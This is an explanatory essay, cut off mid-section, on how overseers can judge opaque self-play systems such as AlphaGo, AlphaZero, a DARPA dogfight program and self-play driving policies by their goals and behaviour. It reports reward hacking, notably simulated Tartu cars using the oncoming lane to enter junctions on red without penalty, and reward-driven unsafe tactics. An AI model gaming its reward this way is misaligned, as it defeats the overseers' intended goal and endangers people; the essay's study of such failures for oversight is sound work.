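# Judging a self-play system by its goal and behaviour when its internals cannot be read

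## How self-play systems learn and why their reasons are hard to read

Self-play is a method of training an artificial intelligence system by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. In a board game, the reward can simply be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Self-play became widely known through Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Researchers have since applied it to chess, poker, video games, simulated traffic and the training of language models.

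Nobody shows a self-play system how to play well, so it can develop strategies that its own makers cannot explain. An overseer, such as a regulator or an engineer who signs off a release, still has to decide whether a given strategy is acceptable, using whatever evidence is available. The kind of evidence depends on how the system learned. The clearest case is a family of game programs that DeepMind presented in 2016 and 2017.

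### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professional Go players, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, that specialists had thought such a result was at least ten years away, and that a few of AlphaGo's moves greatly surprised the commentators. AlphaGo first trained on 30 million positions from human experts' games and then learned through self-play, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

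AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used no human games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's own account, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe a program that starts with completely random play and learns only by playing itself. They also list some simplifications. AlphaGo used one neural network to choose moves and another to predict the winner, while AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for both. Its only input is the black and white stones, whereas AlphaGo also received some hand-designed features. It also doesn't use "rollouts", the fast random games that earlier Go programs played to the end to guess who was ahead.

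AlphaZero followed a few months later and applies nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists everything the program receives about a game, none of which is advice on how to play: the rules, a board-shaped format for positions and moves, and details such as the typical number of legal moves.

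The change of starting point matters to an overseer. The 2016 program first learned by imitating moves that people had chosen, often for reasons they could explain. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did not start from human moves. Their play can still look familiar. For example, AlphaZero found all twelve of the most common human chess openings during its training. But this resemblance comes from chess itself rather than from imitation, so it does not assure an overseer that the program's next move will have a human precedent.

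### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero is built around a single neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a board position *s* and returns a policy and a value estimate. The policy guides the choice of move by giving each one a probability *p*. The value estimate *v* forecasts the result for the side to move. The formulas here are AlphaZero's, in which *v* runs from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

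Before each move, the program runs a tree search, looking ahead through possible continuations instead of playing straight from the policy. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks forward, at each step favouring moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that the policy rates as probable, and that have led to high values so far. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program averages that estimate into the record of every move along the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. The program then counts how often the simulations went through each available move, and these counts, as fractions of the total, are the search probabilities *π*. They are usually a better guide than the raw policy because the search takes into account what could happen next.

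The program plays both sides with the same network, picking each move from the search probabilities until the game ends. It then records the result under the rules, *z*, as +1, 0 or −1. This result is the reward, and it is the only judgement of the quality of play that comes from outside the program.

Every position from the game goes into storage together with its search probabilities and the final result. The program then shifts its weights slightly so as to reduce a quantity called the loss, which Silver and colleagues define (with *θ* for the weights) as

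l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the value estimate was far from the actual result. The second, a sum over all moves, is large when the policy gave little probability to moves that the search favoured. The last term only penalises large weights, and the constant *c* sets how strongly.

The program then plays more games with the new weights. A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better targets to learn from. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version had to win 55% of its games against the best version so far before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this requirement and always plays with its latest weights. In Go, it played 21 million games against itself in 34 hours. Bratko (2018), a computer scientist who works on chess, estimates in the short critical paper *AlphaZero* that the program reached the strength of the best human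 chess players after about 6.9 million games. By comparison, a database of practically all the important games that people have ever played holds 7.1 million. He grants that the comparison is crude.

### One position in one update

Suppose Black is to move in a Go position with three sensible moves, A, B and C. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Move | Policy before | Visits (of 800) | Search probability | Policy after |
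|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.30 | 560 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The network initially gives A a higher probability than B, and its value estimate is 0.10, or a 55% chance that Black wins. The search follows A for several moves, finds low values, and uses most of its simulations on B. Black plays B and wins the game 140 moves later, so *z* is +1.

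The value part of the loss is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and the policy part is 1.09, for a total of 1.90, leaving out the term for the size of the weights. After a small change to the weights that lowers this total, the value estimate is 0.14 and the policy is the one in the last column. The loss for the position is now 0.74 + 1.03 = 1.77. In actual training, each step averages over 4,096 positions, so a single position changes the weights far less than it does here.

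The policy moved towards B because the search had favoured B, and it would have done so even if Black had lost. The result directly changes only the value estimate, and it affects the policy indirectly when improved value estimates steer later searches. The result is also a very rough label. If B was a mediocre move and White blundered an hour later, the value estimate still goes up. Over millions of games, such accidents tend to average out.

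The search found something like a reason against A, the trouble a few moves later, but the program discarded it and stored only the number 0.25. Training changed the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to their targets. Nothing in the loop rewarded the network for organising its knowledge in terms a Go player would recognise.

### What it means to call the system opaque

AlphaZero's developers can print every weight, repeat any calculation and log each simulation in a search. The system is opaque in the narrow sense that people cannot translate this computation into reasons that a person could check.

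The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in 2017 scored a chess position by adding up weighted features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Anyone who wondered why it preferred one position to another could look at the items in the sum. Its choice of move also depended on a search through some 70 million positions a second, so its reasons were still only partly readable. AlphaZero's weights have no such labels. Its search log shows which continuations it examined, but every line in the log ends in a value estimate from the network, which is a number with no explanation of why the position is supposed to be good.

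Bratko illustrates the difficulty with a game that AlphaZero played as White against Stockfish. After Black's eighteenth move, a white knight was under attack at the edge of the board, and a reasonable human player would have withdrawn it. AlphaZero instead moved a rook one file over. Stockfish took the knight and seemed to be winning, but about twenty moves later White had a clear advantage. Bratko finds it very hard to explain why the rook move was good or how AlphaZero found it. He suggests one possible explanation, that AlphaZero's selective search can follow a few lines much deeper than Stockfish's, but nothing in AlphaZero's output could confirm it.

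Bratko's complaint about AlphaZero draws on three criteria that Donald Michie, an early researcher in machine learning, set out in 1988. A system meets the weak criterion if its performance improves with experience. It meets the strong criterion if it can also express what it has learned in explicit symbolic form, and the ultra-strong criterion if people can then use this output to get better at the task themselves. Bratko writes that AlphaZero meets the weak criterion superbly, but that its developers seem to have paid no attention to the other two, so its new knowledge of chess remains "hidden from humans in a black box".

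Bratko wants the machine to teach people chess. An overseer needs less than that, because a person can judge a strategy acceptable without getting better at carrying it out. A system that met the strong criterion would still help the overseer a great deal, because it would provide an explicit statement of what it had learned, which the overseer could check for mistakes. This kind of opacity is also not permanent, and researchers have since recovered some of what AlphaZero's network computes.

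### Behaviour and internals

An overseer therefore has two possible sources of evidence, the system's behaviour and its internals. Behaviour is what the system does, both in ordinary use and in situations the overseer sets up. Internals are the weights, the network's intermediate results and the record of the search. The overseer can use behaviour without a theory of the network, but sees only situations that have come up. If anyone could read the internals, they might also provide evidence about situations that have not yet come up.

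The value estimate is a partial exception. Although the network produces it internally, people can read it because it is trained to predict the result of the game. It can show that the program forecasts a win after giving up a knight, but not why. The network learned to make these forecasts only from games between copies of the same program, so they may not hold against a different kind of opponent.

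### Reward and intended goal

Judging behaviour also requires a standard, and the intended goal is a better one than the reward. The reward is the number that training raises, while the intended goal is what the people responsible want the system to achieve, including limits that the reward may leave out. In Go the two are nearly the same, because the rules define winning, the reward is based on winning, and few people want anything else from a Go program.

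Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, perfect play guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, so a copy of the system is a sensible training partner. Researchers have also used self-play for Stratego, a zero-sum board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces from each other. In driving, people's interests partly agree and partly conflict, which makes it a general-sum game. Two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each may want to go first. How well a driver does depends on what the other drivers are used to doing.

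*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example. A policy is first trained by self-play in a simplified simulator. A second policy, which works from rendered camera views, then learns to copy the first one's planned paths while controlling every road user in the scene. Self-play is attractive because it keeps producing new dangerous encounters, which are rare in recordings of human driving. The drawback is that the policy practises among copies of itself rather than people.

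No rulebook defines good driving the way the rules of Go define a win, so Rowe and colleagues have to construct the reward as a weighted sum of terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and so on. In training, they draw random weights for each simulated driver and give them to the policy as input, so the same policy can drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights. Both styles score well under their own weights. A person has to decide which is acceptable on a public road, because that depends on the intended goal.

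Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots, use "self-play" more loosely, for models that improve by interacting with copies of themselves or with partners that learn alongside them. In one common arrangement, a single model alternates between setting tasks and solving them. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), most of this work is on code and mathematics, because a program can check the answers and provide a reliable reward.

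In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) remove all human text from training. One model, the generator, is trained by reinforcement learning to produce sequences at the edge of what a second model, the learner, can predict. The sequences can follow any pattern that a computer program could generate. The authors hope the learner will cope with natural data, but neither model encounters such data in training, so they have to test separately whether more self-play helps it do so.

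## When a goal can vouch for moves nobody understands

An overseer who cannot read a program's reasons usually still knows what its developers trained it to achieve. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that when a player is strong enough, this goal is also the best available explanation of its moves. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, wrote the essay during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, after the program had won two games with moves that puzzled the professional commentators.

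Yudkowsky starts with chess programs, which people could once describe much as they would describe a person, by saying that a program liked to move its queen or did not understand the centre of the board. As the programs improved, such descriptions stopped helping anyone to guess the next move, and the only explanation left was that the program played the move because it leads to a win. Yudkowsky compares a program of this strength to an imaginary time machine that checks the future and returns a move from which a win will follow. He knows that an ordinary computation produced all of AlphaGo's moves, but he argues that a human observer cannot name in advance any way in which its moves will differ from the time machine's, because anyone who could do so would have found a weakness in the program.

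If Yudkowsky is right, an overseer of such a player does not need a separate justification for each strange move, because it is enough to know that the player wins.

### Surer of the result than of the move

Yudkowsky had worked out the underlying idea eight years earlier in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only look for the best move he can see himself, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the result.

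Another of his essays, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), claims that the more a superior opponent's move surprises a player, the more confident that player should be of losing. One reader commented that random moves are surprising too, and that against someone who plays at random, each surprise is a sign of an easy win.

This situation is usually called Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character far more intelligent than himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, says that as a program becomes more intelligent, observers become less confident that they can predict its exact actions and more confident of the final outcome. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. The programmers could not predict every move, since otherwise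 they could have played as well as Deep Blue, but they knew that it would try to win.

The article also considers random play by imagining an opponent named RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You therefore make the same predictions about each move for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought improbable is bad news for you if Deep Blue makes it, but good news if RandomBlue does.

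Deep Blue plays the move it estimates has the highest chance of winning, so if it plays *z* where you expected *x*, it must have rated *z* above *x*, probably because its search found something in *z* that you missed. You learn nothing about *z* when RandomBlue plays it, because RandomBlue chooses its moves at random.

Vingean uncertainty disappears in very simple games. Anyone can learn perfect play in noughts and crosses, so no program can surprise a person there by playing better. More importantly for an overseer, surprise does not prove strength. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system might search possibilities that people find hard to follow and still be less competent than people. The overseer needs other evidence that the program is strong, usually a record of results.

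*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as an impossibility result, a limit on what AI safety research can achieve. Arbital's account is more hopeful because an observer who can't predict the system's moves can still predict the outcome. How useful that is to an overseer depends on whether the outcome is all that matters.

### When an apparent mistake is the observer's mistake

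Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines how strong a program must be before people should stop second-guessing it. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you, within some domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by the system's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Such a system can be far from perfect. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo fell short of perfect play, but thought human professionals could not detect where. He compares it to the stock market, where prices sometimes turn out to be badly wrong, yet anyone who claims to know in advance which way they will move is almost certainly mistaken.

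Suppose a Go teacher is sure that X is the best move, but the program plays Y. If the program is efficient relative to the teacher, then either X was worse than the teacher thought or Y was better, so the teacher can't conclude that the program blundered.

This argument depends on the words "relative to you". According to Arbital, an ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as efficient, because they will never spot one of its mistakes unaided. But the article does not treat every apparent mistake by a chess program as secretly clever, and it makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to think. In his essay, Yudkowsky applies the argument to machine chess without qualification and ridicules the suggestion that even the smartest human could see a flaw unaided.

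The cautious version seems better for oversight, partly because a regulator can consult a stronger program or pay people to look for weaknesses full time. A program can be efficient relative to everyone who watches it play and still lose to an opponent who has studied it for months.

The definition also measures success by the system's own preferences. People cannot outdo an efficient system at pursuing its goal, but they may not want that goal achieved.

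### Move 37 and move 78

The match against Lee Sedol contains a good case for Yudkowsky's argument and a bad one. In game 2, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played the 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Traditional teaching discouraged such moves because they let the opponent build solid territory along the side. Most professionals would not have considered it, and Lee took unusually long to answer. Google, DeepMind's parent company, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. AlphaGo won the game 174 moves later.

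AlphaGo's win mainly supports its play as a whole and is only weak evidence for move 37, though people now remember the move as brilliant and the explanation "it leads to a win" fits it well. One professional who analysed the game thought control had changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee said he had never felt ahead. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the program's estimated chance of winning had been high from about the midpoint, when the commentators could not tell who was leading. Testing move 37 itself would require playing the position out many times with and without it.

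Three days later, in game 4, Lee made the surprising move. AlphaGo was doing well, and commentators had begun to think Lee's position was hopeless, when he wedged a white stone into the centre on move 78. Google gave this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. AlphaGo answered badly while still estimating its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate dropped sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves from then until move 101, and resigned at move 180.

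An observer who explained those moves by saying that they lead to a win would have been wrong. The 70% estimate may still have been reasonable for the position. Aja Huang of DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had been ahead before move 78, and that a repaired version of the program could keep its advantage. The network had not guided the search to the right reply. If that's correct, the estimate was a fair measure of what good play could achieve from that position, but it was a poor forecast of how AlphaGo would play.

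Yudkowsky posted his essay while AlphaGo was winning game 3. After AlphaGo lost game 4, he added a note conceding that the loss at least partially invalidated the essay. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few were actually stupid. He also admitted that people may still be able to learn to exploit the flaws of a partly superhuman machine for longer than he had expected.

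A small calculation shows how much the bugs matter. Suppose that a program has an ordinary move that wins 55% of the time, and an odd one that looks bad. In 5% of such positions the odd move is secretly strong and wins 80% of the time. In the rest it's as bad as it looks and wins 30%. Suppose also that the program always plays the odd move when it is strong. The numbers are invented, but an observer who sees the odd move can work out the following:

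| How often the program plays the odd move when it is bad | Chance that the odd move was strong | Chance that the program wins |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 80% |
| 2% of the time | 72% | 66% |
| 10% of the time | 34% | 47% |
| Always | 5% | 33% |

If the program makes no errors, an odd move is a very good sign for it. At an error rate of about 5%, an odd move is no better a sign than an ordinary one, and above that rate it is a bad sign. Strong moves whose strength people can't see are rare, so even a modest number of blunders can outnumber them. A program may therefore win nearly all its games even though many of its strangest moves are errors.

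The table also assumes that errors are spread evenly over positions, which game 4 makes doubtful. AlphaGo's mistakes came in a run after a single unexpected move. An observer could not have known from an average error rate that this was one of the bad stretches. The value estimate would have helped only when it collapsed at move 87, eight moves after the first poor reply.

### Winning by half a point

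Some of AlphaGo's moves looked like mistakes simply because the people watching were counting points. The player with more territory at the end of a game of Go wins, and human players usually try to build a lead they can see. In training, AlphaGo received the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, so the reward did not favour larger wins.

DeepMind explained the consequence with a choice between two lines of play:

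| Line of play | Margin if it wins | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 20 points | 80% |
| Safe | 1.5 points | 99% |

AlphaGo takes the safe line. A reviewer who scores moves by territory would prefer the ambitious one. Even if that line loses by 20 points when it fails, the same margin by which it wins when it succeeds, it gains 12 points on average, while the safe line gains less than 1.5. The reviewer would therefore conclude that AlphaGo gave up more than ten points. But the margin of victory doesn't matter under the rules of Go, and the safe line cuts AlphaGo's risk of losing from 20% to 1%.

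When a player is ahead, extra points are useful only as protection against later trouble. Giving up a few can be worthwhile if the exchange removes the opponent's last chance to complicate the game. Late in a won game, even that protection is no longer needed. Nearly every sensible move then wins with almost the same probability, so the program gains nothing from a sharper move and may choose a slack one. Move 167 of game 2 looked like a blatant mistake to the commentators because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the match, suggested that it might be better to regard such a move as a declaration of victory.

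In May 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. It won the first game by half a point after 289 moves, and Ke resigned the other two. Half a point is the smallest possible win, because White's compensation for moving second includes a half point to prevent draws. AlphaGo would give up a bigger lead for a small gain in safety, so its final margin is little evidence of how close the game was. The same score between two people would suggest that either could have won.

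Yudkowsky had written a year earlier that AlphaGo aimed only to make sure it won by at least half a point. After game 4 he was less sure, and wondered whether the games looked even because of a quirk in its search method. He expected stronger programs to show which explanation was right. The half-point win by a much improved version fits his original explanation, though one game is not enough to prove it.

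Yudkowsky calls the reviewer's error an "unforeseen maximum". People assumed that the best way to win was to build a visible lead, because in their experience it was, but the best way turned out to be different. The territory reviewer mistook a common sign of winning for the goal. The same moves could be mistakes under a different goal, though. If the players had agreed to pay each other for every point of the margin, a program that gave up points unnecessarily would cost its backer money, however often it won.

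### Four premises

The argument from goals is persuasive in Go because several assumptions hold there almost unnoticed. To accept a move that nobody understands, an overseer needs all four of these:

1. The system reliably raises its score.
2. The score matches the intended goal.
3. The means open to the system are all acceptable.
4. Present conditions resemble those in which people tested it.

The word "all" in the premise about means follows from Vingean uncertainty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that an AI system building a successor smarter than itself must approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. A person who approves a self-play system is in much the same position. Their approval covers every move the system might make, including moves they would have rejected on sight.

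In Go, the rules nearly guarantee that moves nobody understands are harmless. They define a win, which keeps the score close to the goal, and they define which moves are legal. A computer can enforce these rules, and no legal move injures anybody, so an overseer can approve all legal moves in advance.

Even so, the score counted only wins, so it did not reward AlphaGo for resigning a lost game to avoid wasting the opponent's time. DeepMind's engineers therefore added a rule by hand that made AlphaGo resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold, which they set at 20% for the match against Lee.

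The rules of Go cannot show whether a program will play reliably or cope with changed conditions. Yudkowsky observes that AlphaGo probably chose its moves as if Lee were another copy of itself. An opponent who plays differently can lead such a program into positions where its record is a poor guide to how well it will play. Researchers later confirmed this by training programs specifically to beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program.

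Driving is a harder case for the argument. In an example from *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive. His stated assumptions are that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. These assumptions cover the goal, the driver's reliability and the conditions, but not whether the driver will stop at red lights.

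When a friend is driving, a passenger can take for granted hundreds of limits that nobody has stated, because the friend has a licence to lose and does not want to die in a crash. The passenger can therefore treat an odd turn as a short cut. A driving policy trained by self-play has only the limits that its developers put into the reward or built into the controls. If it suddenly swerves, knowing that it nearly always arrives does not settle whether the swerve was acceptable, because the other people on the road have interests too.

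Unlike the rules of Go, the traffic code cannot settle which moves are acceptable or how to score the result. Some legal manoeuvres are unacceptable in context, such as passing a group of small children at the full speed limit, and some illegal ones are sensible, such as crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree. The developers also have to choose the weights in the score themselves.

The gap is even wider in combat. A simulated dogfight can have a score as clear as the one in Go, with the program winning if it shoots down the other aircraft. Suppose the program learns to fly straight at its opponent and fire at the last moment. If the simulator ends the fight at the first hit, the program gets a full win for an attack that, in a real fight, could send its own aircraft into the wreckage.

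## Stating the goal and the limits on how it may be reached

One program learned to fight in much this way. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest in which eight AI systems flew simulated F-16 fighters armed only with a forward-facing gun. The winning system, built by a small contractor called Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot in all five rounds. The pilot, who flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset, never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom.

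Heron used a variant of self-play. The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight* reports that its developers trained more than 100 AI pilots with different goals, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. They then made another AI pilot fight all of them repeatedly, so that it would not specialise in one kind of opponent. The resulting program turned towards the enemy at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. A Navy squadron commander who analysed the fights for The War Zone listed its accurate shooting from the front first among the things that stood out.

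American pilots are not allowed to fight like this in training. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), fighters normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart. Pilots must also stop any nearly head-on gun attack once the range is below 9,000 feet.

One of two readings of the tactic is that it is a defect. The 500-foot limit exists mainly to prevent accidents, but the Center for Public Integrity notes that it also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. If the simulator left out debris, the program learned attacks that are much more dangerous than they appeared in training.

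The tactic may also be legitimate outside training. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering*, a flight-training manual, includes the same 500-foot limit but describes it as a training rule, and reminds pilots that in the real world they must consider what the adversary can do. An uncrewed aircraft can also take risks that no trainee should. Peter Singer, a military analyst at the think tank New America, suggested that AI-flown aircraft could be sacrificed to draw fire away from human pilots. A commander might accept such an aircraft flying into debris.

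The 5–0 score does not show which reading is right, because both accept that the program won. It is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the program received its opponent's exact position and speed, while the pilot had to find the program's aircraft in a low-resolution headset. In Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Heron's representative conceded that the set-up put the pilot at a disadvantage. The DARPA officer in charge told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". But even a fair contest would have left the question open, because the two sides disagree about what people want from the aircraft. Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* reports that in September 2023 a modified F-16 under AI control fought a human-piloted one in the air. The AI-controlled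 aircraft, which carried safety pilots who never had to take over, could not have been called expendable.

### Writing the specification

An overseer can settle much of this in advance by writing a specification. It should state the intended result, the means forbidden even when they would achieve it, the side effects that count, and who decides doubtful cases. For an air-combat program, the intended result might be to shoot down the enemy and return to base. The forbidden means might include any pass closer than 500 feet when either aircraft has people aboard. The side effects would include debris, damage to the program's own aircraft and danger to people on the ground. A named commander would decide whether a mission justified an exception.

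Before watching the system perform, the overseer should state the goal and the limits on how it may be reached. After a 5–0 win, it is tempting to set limits that allow whatever the winner did.

The U.S. Air Force instruction is a useful model because it provides for exceptions. The minimum distance rises from 500 to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather, and around bombers and tankers. If two sets of rules conflict, pilots follow the stricter one. A unit that wants an exemption must apply to a named authority, every approval has an expiry date, and the director of an exercise must tell all participants about the exemption beforehand.

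The instruction allows for "sound pilot judgement" in situations it does not clearly define. A self-play system has no such judgement, so its specification needs a different fallback, such as breaking off the attack or handing control to a person.

The overseer then goes through the specification and compares each entry with the reward:

- Does the reward contain a term for it?
- Does that term measure the same thing as the entry?
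- Is the term large enough that breaking the limit never pays?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, training gave the system no dependable incentive to behave well on that point. The system may still have learned to do so for some other reason, but the overseer should examine its conduct there with particular care.

People write the reward for most learned systems, so it can be compared with the stated goal and limits even when the network is opaque. This requires the developers to disclose the exact formula. "We penalise collisions" is too vague, because it leaves out which contacts count and how large the penalty is for each.

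### The same result by different conduct

Rejecting systems that get poor results doesn't remove the need for a specification, because very different conduct can lead to the same result. Behavioural scientists call this equifinality. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, explain it with two negotiators who win the same discount for their clients. Anyone who sees only the discount will rate them equally, even though one listens carefully and finds values that both parties share while the other makes threats.

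Cherep and colleagues write mainly about agents built on language models, but some of their evidence comes from reinforcement learning for simulated robots. In one experiment from 2021, researchers limited a controller to switching its motors fully on or fully off. On standard benchmarks, it scored as well as conventional controllers, which can use any setting in between. Such jerky control can damage a real machine, but the score did not include wear.

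Another experiment, from 2023, compared learned walking policies with simple oscillators that repeated a fixed rhythm and ignored the sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned policies got much worse and the oscillators kept working. The researchers had to change the conditions to find this difference, whereas looking at the actions would have exposed the jerky controller.

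Equifinality, or reaching the same result in different ways, is harmless in Go, where every legal way of winning is acceptable. Some differences in conduct are harmless elsewhere too. Two taxi drivers can take different streets to the station without either doing anything wrong. The overseer can use the specification to decide which differences to look for. Without one, the overseer may miss threats or object to harmless differences, such as an unfamiliar route.

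### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give an example of what this comparison can reveal in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained driving policies entirely by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policies in a real car. They followed the approach of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play driving system with a very low reported accident rate in simulation. Each training episode put 32 simulated vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a square 200 metres across for 20 to 40 seconds.

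The reward had eight terms. A vehicle gained reward for reaching waypoints on its route, staying near the centre of its lane, pointing along the road and keeping moving. It lost reward for hitting another vehicle, hitting the edge of the road, crossing the stop line at a red light, and braking or turning too hard. The entries on the left below are a plausible specification for a city car, but the researchers did not write them.

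| Entry in the specification | Matching term in the reward |
|---|---|
| Reach the destination | 0.25 for each waypoint |
| Do not enter a junction on red | A penalty of up to 1 for touching the stop line while it is red |
| Stop at stop signs | None |
| Let pedestrians cross at crossings | None |
| Keep a safe distance from other vehicles | A penalty only if they collide |

Sisask and colleagues then tested their policies in CARLA, a driving simulator that keeps its own count of infractions. Their better policy had about as many collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as Gigaflow, so a reviewer who counted only crashes would have rated the two systems about the same. On one set of routes, however, their policy's overall driving score was 29, against 93 for Gigaflow. That score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions, and red-light and stop-sign violations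 contributed heavily to the gap.

The researchers inspected 110 of the red-light violations by hand and estimate that in about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car had already crossed the stop line. Their training penalised a car for touching the line while the light was red. CARLA records a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes, even if it crossed the line legally. The researchers think this mismatch explains the violations. If they're right, the cars did what training had taught them, and the overseer has to decide which definition of a violation matches the intended goal. The specification should probably also cover yellow lights, because the reward had no penalty for crossing on yellow.

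The remaining 16%, about 18 cases, arose from how the training simulator represented a red light. It drew a coloured line across the lane entering the junction but not across the oncoming lane. The cars had learned to use the oncoming lane to drive round the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty. This is reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose, in this case keeping cars out of the junction on red.

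At the settings used in the tests, a car lost 1 point for crossing a red line, as much as it earned from four waypoints. Waiting for green delayed the next waypoints. The detour avoided the penalty and most of the delay, although other reward terms may have slightly penalised driving on the wrong side. The problem would not have been visible in a log of penalties from training, so somebody had to watch the cars to find it.

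Gigaflow ran very few red lights in the same tests, even though, to the best of the researchers' knowledge, it represented traffic lights and penalised running red ones in a very similar way. A policy therefore won't necessarily use a loophole in its reward. Gigaflow's network was about ten times as large, and it trained on CARLA's own maps, but the study did not test whether either difference was the cause.

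Stop signs raised another problem. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations and sorted them into three groups:

| What the car did | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Drove through when no other vehicle was there, or none that it had to deal with | 62% | 73 |
| Stopped to give way, but before or after the sign | 24% | 28 |
| Did not stop, and created a dangerous situation | 14% | 16 |

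The 73 or so cars that met no conflicting traffic broke the traffic code, but they did what their developers wanted. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there. The developers therefore treated every stop or yield line as a yield line and did not want cars to stop unless they had to give way. If a traffic authority objects, it is objecting to the goal the developers chose, and more training towards that goal will not help.

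The cars that stopped in the wrong place achieved most of what a stop sign is for. Whether that is good enough depends on the junction, because a car that stops late may be on a pedestrian crossing. The 16 or so dangerous cases are failures under either version of the rule. Counting all 117 cases as dangerous would overstate the danger about sevenfold, but blaming them all on the map would overlook the ones that could hurt people.

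The researchers also tested whether the policy responded to stop lines. They set up 63 encounters on the Tartu map between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the vehicle on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The vehicles had learned to avoid each other, but the tests gave no evidence that they used the stop lines to decide who should go first.

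The overseer has to define yielding before a yielding rate can be interpreted. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, drove past behind them in 71%, and cut in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which gives a rate of 85% for pedestrians already crossing. A person crossing with a small child might not count it, and if the specification required cars to stop, the rate would be 14%.

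### Sportsmanship in Gran Turismo

Racing drivers must keep to limits that nobody has defined exactly. Light contact between cars is common and acceptable, but a driver who gains from knocking a rival off the track deserves a penalty. Officials called stewards judge each incident in context, including how the contact affected the other car's race.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony's AI researchers tried to put sportsmanship into the reward for Gran Turismo Sophy, a program they built to play the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo Sport. The program earned reward for progress round the track and for gaining ground on nearby opponents, and it lost reward for leaving the course or hitting a wall. The game's data showed when two cars touched but not who was to blame.

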